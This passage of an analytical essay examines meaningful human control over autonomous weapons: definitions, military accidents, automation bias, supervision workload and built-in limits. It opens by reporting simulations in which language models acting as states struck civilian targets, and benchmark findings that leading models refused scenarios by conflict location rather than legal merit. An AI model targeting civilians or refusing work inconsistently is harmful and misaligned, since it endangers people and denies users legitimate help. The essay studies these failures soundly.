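Models did worse when they had to act. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as states and chose what to attack. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Tolerance for civilian casualties also rose as the crises went on. These models are now old, and Drinkall doesn't claim that every decision had one correct answer.

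*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It tests nine models by asking them to recommend a course of action in 136 anonymised scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945. Military law experts turned the legal principles into checklists, and three AI models used these to judge the answers. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its recommendations satisfied.

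| Models | Compliance with IHL |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0%, 88.5%, 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that can run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that identified the relevant constraint usually complied with it, so most failures seem to have occurred when a model missed the constraint. The scores warrant some caution because the three AI judges were also among the nine models tested, and two of those judges received the highest scores.

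Refusal rates were a poor guide to compliance with IHL. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, yet Claude complied more often when it answered. The three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable, so the refusals appear to have depended on the conflict's location rather than on IHL.

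The results for small models matter most for a weapon, because a munition that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models to make them faster, compliance fell further, in one case from 31.0% to 7.5%. The compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to make a decision, longer than the five seconds the researchers allowed. The scenarios also described the battlefield in words, so the models did not have to recognise anything.

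Li and colleagues conclude that current models are not ready for autonomous use in such settings. But their study cannot settle Arkin's argument, because it compared the models with one another and not with officers facing the same scenarios. A 92% compliance rate might be lower than a well-rested brigade staff's but higher than an exhausted one's.

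## What does meaningful human control require of a design?

If armies cannot yet rely on software to apply the law, people must keep some control over what a weapon does. Meaningful human control is the principle that this control must be substantive, not merely formal. Most participants in the debate accept some version of it, including governments that dislike the phrase. They disagree about what people must control and when, and the answer could determine whether the armoured-vehicle weapon needs a radio link.

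### From a British campaign to a three-part test

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapon systems would "always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system applied the law properly.

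The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, drew attention to the conflict. Nobody would launch a weapon without setting some parameters for its mission, Article 36 (2013) observed in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, so that alone could not count as sufficient control. It asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

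- *Information.* The people planning and running the attack know enough about the target area, the reason the system has proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
- *Action.* An operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several target objects, but on this account, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Sending ten anti-armour weapons against one column of vehicles might count as a single attack, but sending them to patrol a district all day probably would not.

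The words "over individual attacks" soon dropped out of use. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that "meaningful human control" could now mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) or over each attack. These meanings lead to different designs. An abort command gives some control over the weapon, while control over its critical functions suggests an approval step. Control over the attack might require neither, if the crew knows the area well and keeps the flight short.

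Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armies already use. A group of academic campaigners had proposed that commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet they think the pilot is clearly in control. They conclude that meaningful control has three components:

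1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

A weapon that nobody can recall could pass this test, as some missiles already do. But like the earlier comparison with artillery, the comparison with a rock is limited, because a rock does not choose between targets in flight. The crew of the armoured-vehicle weapon therefore needs to know much more at launch than someone throwing a rock does.

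Horowitz and Scharre take no position on whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or a way of meeting existing ones. The answer affects what a designer has to prove. If meaningful control is a way of meeting existing requirements, evidence that soldiers can use the weapon lawfully is enough. If it is a new requirement, a weapon that satisfied every existing rule of IHL would still be illegal without meaningful human control.

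### Judgment, control or both

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, American officials avoided the word "control" because it can suggest a tool that depends on constant human input. American delegates to the GGE also argued that an operator who approves the system's recommendations by reflex might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgment. They added that automation can carry out a human judgment. For example, an officer who decides that a weapon must never strike near a school, and has engineers program that limit, has exercised judgment even if she is asleep when the limit takes effect.

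The delegates were right about the button, but their example better supports requiring both judgment and control than dropping control. The directive contains some of both. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended, it must seek further human input or break off. Firlej and Taeihagh call this direct control, as distinct from indirect control, which is the trust people can have in the weapon's performance.

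The GGE's draft of December 2025 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates had argued over it that May, according to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025). Supporters included Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and the ICRC, as well as Austria and Belgium, which would have preferred "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. The American delegation objected that states already understood such terms differently and that treating judgement and control as one standard would leave even more room for interpretation. Several delegations distinguished the terms in a way that designers can use, with judgement covering decisions such as whether, where and when to use the weapon, and control covering the means of limiting its effects.

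None of the wordings has an agreed legal meaning, but a plausible reading of each gives different results for the armoured-vehicle weapon.

| Wording | What it permits that the others might not | What it would probably exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks | Very little, since it sets a minimum for every attack, wherever it takes place | A weapon that patrols all day and makes a series of separate attacks |
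| Appropriate levels of human judgment | A weapon whose effects nobody can limit after launch, if people judged well when they designed and launched it | An operator who approves every strike by reflex |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | A sliding amount of control, such as none after launch over an empty plain and a live supervisor near a village | A weapon that people can stop but do not understand, or understand but cannot limit |

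The timing of human control matters more than the term used for it. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany told the consultation that the law does not always require direct control while the weapon selects and engages a target, and Germany expected people to exercise most of their control beforehand. Human Rights Watch replied that meaningful control has to come at the time of the attack, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. A crew could launch the armoured-vehicle weapon without a link on the German view, if the operating limits were tight enough, but not on the Human Rights Watch view.

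Human Rights Watch also objected to letting the context set the level of control, because an army that owns a weapon designed for empty places may later use it in crowded ones. That risk is real, but it is a better reason to build in boundaries that a crew cannot widen than to require somebody to approve every strike in a desert.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to explain what makes control meaningful, whatever the person's position in the system, using the idea of "guidance control" from the debate about free will. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if they reach it by their own reasoning and would have responded to good reasons for acting otherwise. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives the example of an expert archer who senses the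 wind and shoots during a lull. A novice who shoots rashly lacks meaningful control, even though both archers release the string themselves.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from people to machines with two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* means that one can always trace an outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates the conditions and requires that person to have a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. It compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity.

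In the battle for the bridge, the commander has reasons to stop tanks heading for it, to leave farmers alone, to spare a crew that surrenders and to call off the attack once the bridge is gone. The weapon tracks these reasons if its behavior changes when the relevant facts change. Testers can check this by changing one fact at a time. Suppose they run 100 simulated encounters with a tank, then repeat them with the crew standing outside, hands raised. If the weapon strikes 90 times in the first set and 88 in the second, it is responding to the shape of the hull and hardly at all to the surrender.

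Designers could improve tracking by adding a camera and a person who can abort the mission. In the case of the destroyed bridge, they would also need a way to get the news from headquarters to that person. A cruder substitute is to end the mission after a set time, which helps only if elapsed time is a fair guide to how the battle has changed.

The tracing condition requires someone who knew that the software sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks, knew that the weapon would fly over farmland, and understood what that could mean for a farmer. The condition is met if the captain who launched the weapon knew all this. It may also be met if an engineer at the manufacturer did, which is a weakness of the condition because the engineer may have had no say in where the army used the weapon.

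Tracking also has a weakness, because it requires a weapon to respond to *moral* reasons and somebody must decide which reasons count. An obedient weapon could respond perfectly to the reasons of a commander who wanted to terrorise a village, but the condition excludes those reasons because they aren't moral. IHL supplies an obvious minimum standard for deciding this.

Both conditions can fail even with a human in the loop. Suppose a red triangle appears on an operator's map whenever the weapon finds a match, and she has eight seconds to approve the strike. The triangle looks the same for a tank, an ambulance and a tank whose crew is surrendering, and her orders are to approve every triangle inside the authorised area. A week ago the supplier sent new recognition software, which nobody has tested on farm vehicles. The officer who authorised the mission read the trial report for the old version.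 The new software marks a tractor as a match, and the operator approves the strike.

Tracking fails because the fact that mattered, that the target was a tractor, did not affect what the operator or the weapon did. Tracing fails because neither the operator, the officer nor the supplier understood how the new software would behave over farmland. Investigators could still blame the officer or the supplier for carelessness. But the army had used a weapon that nobody properly understood, and giving the operator a button did not change that.

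Conversely, a Harpy-type weapon over an empty ridge could satisfy both conditions with a human out of the loop, provided that its crew understands which signals trigger it and the weapon breaks off its attack when the radar stops emitting. Asaro and O'Connell would disagree, because they want a human decision close in time to each attack. Tracking and tracing can't settle that dispute, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present them as necessary conditions, and a weapon that meets both may still not be under meaningful human control.

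### Three kinds of control

Designers need to know where to apply control as well as what it should achieve. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross worked on this together. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, start from two things a user must be able to do: be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and exercise judgment and intent in each attack. They then sort the available measures into three kinds:

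- *Control over the weapon's parameters* limits the types of target, the area, the duration and the force of the weapon's effects, and adds fail-safe mechanisms.
- *Control over the environment* keeps civilians away, for instance through an exclusion zone at sea or barriers and warnings on land.
- *Control through human-machine interaction* lets trained people supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it.

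More of one can make up for less of another. In the earlier example with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, 4 of the weapon's 13 matches were false, a 31% risk of striking a civilian vehicle. Suppose the army wants to reduce this to 10%, which means cutting the 4 false matches to 1. With invented figures, it could do so in any of these ways:

| Kind of control | Change | Strikes that could go ahead |
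|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A better target profile wrongly matches 0.5% of civilian vehicles instead of 2%, and still finds as many tanks | 9 correct, 1 false |
| Environment | The army keeps traffic out until only 50 civilian vehicles remain | 9 correct, 1 false |
| Human-machine interaction | A supervisor stops three in four of the mistaken strikes and none of the correct ones | 9 correct, 1 false |

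If the army relies on the supervisor alone and the enemy jams the link, the risk returns to 31%. Boulanin and colleagues therefore advise armies that expect jamming to rely more on other measures, such as tighter limits on targets and a fail-safe mechanism. They apply similar reasoning to a ship under attack by many missiles at once. Its crew cannot judge each missile in time, so the weapon and its surroundings need stricter limits. A weapon that loiters for longer needs a narrower target profile and a smaller area.

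The three measures in the table are not equivalent. Keeping traffic away also protects people who would otherwise be driving beside a real tank, which a better profile does not. Of the three, only the supervisor might notice a surrender. The army may not be able to choose freely among them, since it can put barriers around its own base but seldom on a road the enemy holds.

Boulanin and colleagues say that one kind of control can replace another only to a limited extent. They expect armies to need limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings and human supervision in most foreseeable circumstances, and they say that users must still make the legal judgments after clearing an area. Supervision might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases where the targets are vehicles or other objects. But limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough when the targets are people, because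 a person's legal protection can change from one moment to the next.

Their scheme also affects how a weapon is classified. They argue that if an operator only rubber-stamps the machine's choice of target, the weapon could in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. The red triangle would be an example. An army could not avoid the rules on autonomous weapons just by adding that button.

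### From a principle to tests

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted to give engineers something more specific than tracking and tracing, so they proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. They illustrated these with automated cars and hiring software, but the properties also apply fairly well to the armoured-vehicle weapon.

| Property | What it would mean for the weapon | A possible test |
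|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally acceptable use and stays inside it | The army specifies where the weapon can work and where it ought to be used | Does the weapon refuse a mission outside the domain, and stop if it drifts out? |
| People and machine represent the situation in compatible ways | The screen separates tanks, ambulances and unidentified vehicles, as the weapon's software does | Can operators predict what the weapon will strike in a set of sample scenes? |
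| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | The officer who answers for a strike is able to refuse or stop it | In a rehearsal, did that officer have the information, the time and a working command? |
| The machine's actions link explicitly to people who know they are responsible | Each strike leads back to settings that a named person signed | Can an investigator get from a randomly chosen strike to the names? |

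The idea of a domain comes from the car industry, where engineers list the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary to this technical one. A hammer can injure a person, but that is not an acceptable use of it. Similarly, the army might decide that the weapon should never fly over villages, even if trials show that it recognises tanks there in daylight.

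Matching responsibility to authority removes the weakness in tracing, because the army could no longer trace a strike to an engineer alone if that engineer understood the software but had no say over the mission. Explicit links could help operators as well as investigators. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which applies meaningful human control to AI in general, argues that accountability becomes clearer when people can prove that they met their reasonable control obligations at the critical stage.

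Testing whether operators can predict the weapon's choices may be the most useful of the four, because it measures understanding directly and does not depend on a theory of control. If trained crews correctly predict 48 of 50 simulated outcomes, they probably understand the weapon in those conditions. If they predict only 30, a better abort button will not make up for their poor understanding. The main difficulty in moving from cars to weapons is that an enemy will try to push a weapon outside the conditions it was designed for, which other drivers rarely do to a car, so testers would need somebody to play the enemy.

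*Taming Killer Robots*, a military proposal by Cook, would judge whether a weapon meets the standard of meaningful human control by assessing time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are easy to measure, but a weapon could stay within both limits while its operator understood nothing about it.

### Is the term too vague for engineers?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that "meaningful human control", if left undefined, could become an "empty platitude" that seemed to resolve problems it had left open. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that even supporters of the requirement have not agreed on what it means. At the 2025 consultation, South Korea asked for a footnote or a single page explaining the GGE's wording, while the United States wanted delegates to discuss specific measures instead.

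Article 36 replied there that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" that more specific rules have to fill out. This answer is good but incomplete. Bridge engineers work from load limits and inspection intervals that someone derived from the general term "safe", and the term remains useful for judging whether those limits are good enough. The tests above show that people can derive requirements from meaningful control in much the same way.

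The answer is weaker where supporters disagree about substance. An engineer cannot design a compromise between Germany, which would accept control exercised mostly before launch, and Human Rights Watch, which would not. An army that writes "meaningful human control" into a contract should therefore answer four questions that Boulanin and colleagues set out: who exercises the control, over what, when and how. For the armoured-vehicle weapon, the contract might give figures that an engineer could build to, though critics could dispute them. It might say that the launching officer must be able to stop any strike until five seconds before impact, and that the weapon must end its mission after 30 seconds without a link.

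### One operator or a whole organisation?

Another criticism is that the idea of one person at the controls does not fit how armies fight. In the planned air strikes that Horowitz and Scharre describe, lawyers, staff and commanders authorise the target, the pilot carries out a mission that others have defined, and each person answers for their own part. Some scholars conclude that NATO's targeting procedures, if staff follow them properly, already preserve meaningful control over an autonomous weapon.

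The description is accurate, and it is compatible with the accounts of control above. Tracing requires a person somewhere in the chain, and Boulanin and colleagues expect several users to share control of one weapon. But they insist that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where people can judge the particular attack. Staff who approve "enemy tanks north of the river" in the morning cannot know which tank will be next to an occupied farmhouse at noon.

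Sharing control can also leave nobody with enough of it. In the bridge example, headquarters may have the news while only the launch crew has the abort command, so nobody stops the weapon. The army needs either a channel that gets the news to the crew in time or an abort command at headquarters. Either way, it also needs one named officer whose job is to use the command. Designers can provide the channel and the command, but the army has to appoint the officer.

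## Can a person in or on the loop exercise real control?

An officer with an abort command can still fail to use it. She has to notice that something is wrong, doubt what she sees on the screen or hears from colleagues, and act in time. American air-defence crews have failed to do this more than once, and official inquiries explain a good deal about why. Like someone supervising the armoured-vehicle weapon, the crews had to decide within minutes, from symbols and numbers, whether an object they could not see was a lawful target.

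### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, displays and missile control. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner flew towards the ship, and its pilot did not answer repeated radio warnings.

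The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares data tapes recovered from the ship with what the crew remembered. The two accounts differ on almost every important point.

| | What Aegis recorded near the moment of firing | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 13,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
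| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder code, which an aircraft sends to identify itself | A civilian code throughout the flight | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the zone where his equipment picked up codes stayed near Bandar Abbas until he moved it by hand. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced that the airliner was an F-14, and most of his colleagues accepted this.

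The altitude error is harder to explain. The consoles displayed the correct altitude, yet a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously makes the data fit. The petty officer may also have misread range as altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. The captain's large screens could not display altitude in real time.

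Radar detected the airliner about seven minutes before the captain decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. He did show some caution. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When one officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, he raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. He fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

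Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably had not settled the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. These were American officers judging an American ship, so there is reason for caution about their finding that nobody was culpable. But their evidence about the crew's errors is strong, because it comes from the ship's own tapes.

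The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of automation bias. The machine had the correct altitude and the crew believed one another instead.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Crews of the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, made nearly the opposite mistake in the 2003 Iraq war. On 22 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the crew. They sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

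Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.

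A second check gives little protection if it repeats the first one's mistake. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The battery had notified a coordination centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track, according to a Central Command summary in the AI Incident Database.

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), written for the Army Research Laboratory, gives the share against friendly aircraft as 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design.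 But this war involved only nine engagements of enemy missiles, alongside some 41,000 coalition flights.

With those numbers, even very good software would be untrustworthy. Suppose it recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration. It would raise about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. A crew who knew this would check every symbol carefully, but the Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

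Hawley blames the operators least. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. Army investigators criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Disciplining the crew who shot down the Tornado would not have corrected anything if, as Central Command concluded, they had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense" (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

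### Machine, interface and training

The two best-documented cases went wrong in different places.

| Source of failure | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | None of importance. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately and was never meant to identify types of aircraft | The software classified an aircraft as a missile |
| Interface | The listening zone did not follow the selected aircraft, and the large screens lacked altitude | The screen gave the crew a classification in the form of a symbol |
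| Training and procedure | Officers passed on critical reports without checking them, and the Navy needed more practice with airliners near a battle | Crews practised generic threats, not false alarms |
| Circumstances | A gun battle, a jammed gun and violent turns | Missing codes, poor communications and a faulty transponder |

The Patriot crew and the officers on the Vincennes both needed a quick way to check a claim against independent evidence, and the habit of doing so. Telling operators to trust machines less would have helped the Patriot crew, but it would have been bad advice for the officers on the Vincennes. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that the Aegis screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

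Better equipment has not ended such accidents. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed another, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents are rare and each has many causes, so psychologists have tried to isolate automation bias in experiments. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, they complied about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

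In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) report a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make operators trust it too readily, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

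In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had volunteers in a simulated drone mission classify people as enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

None of these experiments tested serving crews on their own equipment. Soldiers have more training and more at stake, which could make them more careful, but they also work under orders and time pressure. The Patriot inquiries suggest that military training can strengthen the bias if it rewards speed and trust in the machine. A good test would give experienced crews a realistic mission with a few planted errors and compare their decisions with and without the machine's recommendation.

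### Twenty seconds for a name

Press reports from Gaza describe human checks that were quicker than any of these. Lavender, an Israeli military system that identifies people as suspected militants, is a decision aid and not an autonomous weapon. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an article in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

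The Israeli military disputed this, telling the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders have no records that could settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers in a hurry may ignore a rule requiring independent examination. If the officers' description is right, the check was poorly suited to catching the likely errors. Confirming that a target was male would reveal a mistake if the system had listed a woman, but not if it had misidentified a male teacher as a fighter.

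### How much does the person contribute?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to quantify the human contribution. It distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone, from causal responsibility, that person's actual influence on what happens. An operator can have full role responsibility but almost no causal responsibility. She may then become what some scholars call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when the system fails.

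Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and an even chance between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit. In its simplest form, the measure is

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, here a strike or no strike, and Y is everything the automated part detects and recommends. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows Y, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human share is 0 if knowing Y is enough to predict every outcome, and 1 if it doesn't help.

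Suppose the armoured-vehicle weapon examines 100 vehicles and requests permission to strike 50 of them. The operator approves all 50, so the weapon strikes half the vehicles and H(Z) is 1 bit. But anyone who knows which vehicles the weapon asked to strike also knows which ones it struck, so H(Z | Y) is 0. The human share is therefore 0 ÷ 1, or zero, even though no strike could happen without her approval.

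Now suppose she looks at the camera images and rejects 10 of the 50 requests. The weapon then strikes 40 of the 100 vehicles, so H(Z) is about 0.97 bits. The outcome is certain for the 50 vehicles that the weapon ignored. Each of the 50 requested vehicles has an 80% chance of being struck, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The average over all 100 is 0.36 bits, so the human share is 0.36 ÷ 0.97, or about 37%.

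Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions, and that policies that only keep a human in the loop are therefore misleading. This is a strong objection to a rule that requires only an approval button, but a weaker one to fuller accounts of meaningful human control, which already require that the person understand the situation.

The measure also has limits as a guide to design. The formula measures influence, not good judgment, so an operator who rejected 10 requests by drawing lots would score the same 37% as one who spotted 10 tractors. If the weapon never made a mistake, an operator who examined every image would approve every request and score zero. Douer and Meyer also assume that conditions stay stable and that analysts know how both person and machine perform, and they do not account for time. An army should therefore use the score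 alongside a count of how many mistaken requests the operator stops.

### One supervisor, twenty weapons

The time a supervisor needs is easier to calculate. Suppose an army keeps 20 weapons that target armoured vehicles in the air, replacing each one that strikes, and each sends six requests an hour. If one supervisor needs 30 seconds to examine a request, the 120 requests fill her entire hour, leaving no time to take a break, ask headquarters a question or look again at a doubtful image.

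In practice she would fall behind, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before she can begin on a request:

average wait = 30 seconds × b ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of her time that requests take up.

| Weapons per supervisor | Share of her time | Average wait before she looks |
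|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 18 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in 2 minutes 15 seconds. With 18 weapons, the supervisor would often be judging surroundings the tank had already left, unless the image updated while the request waited. Giving her 15 seconds per request instead of 30 would nominally halve the workload, but it would also halve the time she has to notice a red cross.

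### Approval, veto and silence

The choice between approval and veto determines what happens to the requests the supervisor never reaches. In the earlier example with 200 civilian vehicles, 9 of every 13 matches were correct. Suppose she gets to only 90 of the 120 requests in an hour. The other 30 include about 21 armoured vehicles and 9 civilian ones. If the weapon needs her approval, all 30 requests lapse, and the army loses about 21 chances to hit an armoured vehicle. If she has only a veto, all 30 strikes go ahead, including about 9 on civilian vehicles.

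At least for this weapon, there should therefore be no strike if the operator doesn't respond. A tank that escapes is a loss, and could be a grave one during the battle for the bridge, but the weapon can usually keep searching. The case for a veto is much better on a ship under missile attack, where waiting for approval could get the crew killed and there are few civilians nearby. Patriot illustrates the danger of using procedures made for such an attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Designers who offer both modes should make approval the default and record who switched to veto and why.

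If an army insists on a veto, designers can at least start the countdown when the request appears in front of the supervisor rather than when the weapon sends it. With 16 weapons and a 60-second countdown that starts at sending, the average request would wait in the queue until the countdown had run out, before the supervisor had seen it. Starting the countdown later would prevent the queue from causing unexamined strikes, although inattention could still cause them.

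Designers can also cap the number of weapons per supervisor in software, so that a commander short of staff cannot quietly double the number. A cap of ten would leave the supervisor in this example half her time for difficult cases. Designers should base the cap on trials with real crews, because people may start to miss errors well before they run out of time.

The display should help the operator disagree with the machine. MIT Technology Review describes how Patriot presents its computers' conclusions as icons, which give the operator little basis for questioning them. For the armoured-vehicle weapon, a better screen would show the current image, the features that produced the match, the most likely alternative and anything that conflicts with the classification. On the Vincennes, an automatic warning that an aircraft reported as descending was climbing might have prompted someone to check.

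A confidence figure can mislead an operator if it measures the wrong thing. The weapon in the example recognises 90% of armoured vehicles, but only 69% of its requests are correct, and that share falls as civilian traffic grows. An operator who sees "90%" beside each request will probably trust it too much. She needs to know how likely each request is to be correct in the area where it is made. That probability depends on an estimate of local traffic, so the screen should also show the estimate's age and a plausible range.

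Better recognition makes errors rarer, and few people stay alert for rare errors. If only one request in 1,000 were wrong, a supervisor handling 120 an hour would meet a mistake about once every eight hours, after approving hundreds of good requests. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An army could do the same by planting false requests in simulated missions, which would give crews practice at refusing and measure how many errors they catch. If they stop only one planted error in ten, the army should set the weapon's other limits as if it had no supervisor.

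## Which limits on targets, place and time should be built in?

Supervision fails if the supervisor is inattentive or the radio link is down. Designers can instead limit in advance what the weapon can do. A weapon that can strike only tanks, only inside a 3-kilometre circle and only for the next 20 minutes keeps to those limits whether or not anyone is watching. An officer then makes the main human judgment before launch, by deciding whether every strike the limits allow would be acceptable. An officer may be able to judge that for one valley over 15 minutes, but could not for a whole province over a week.

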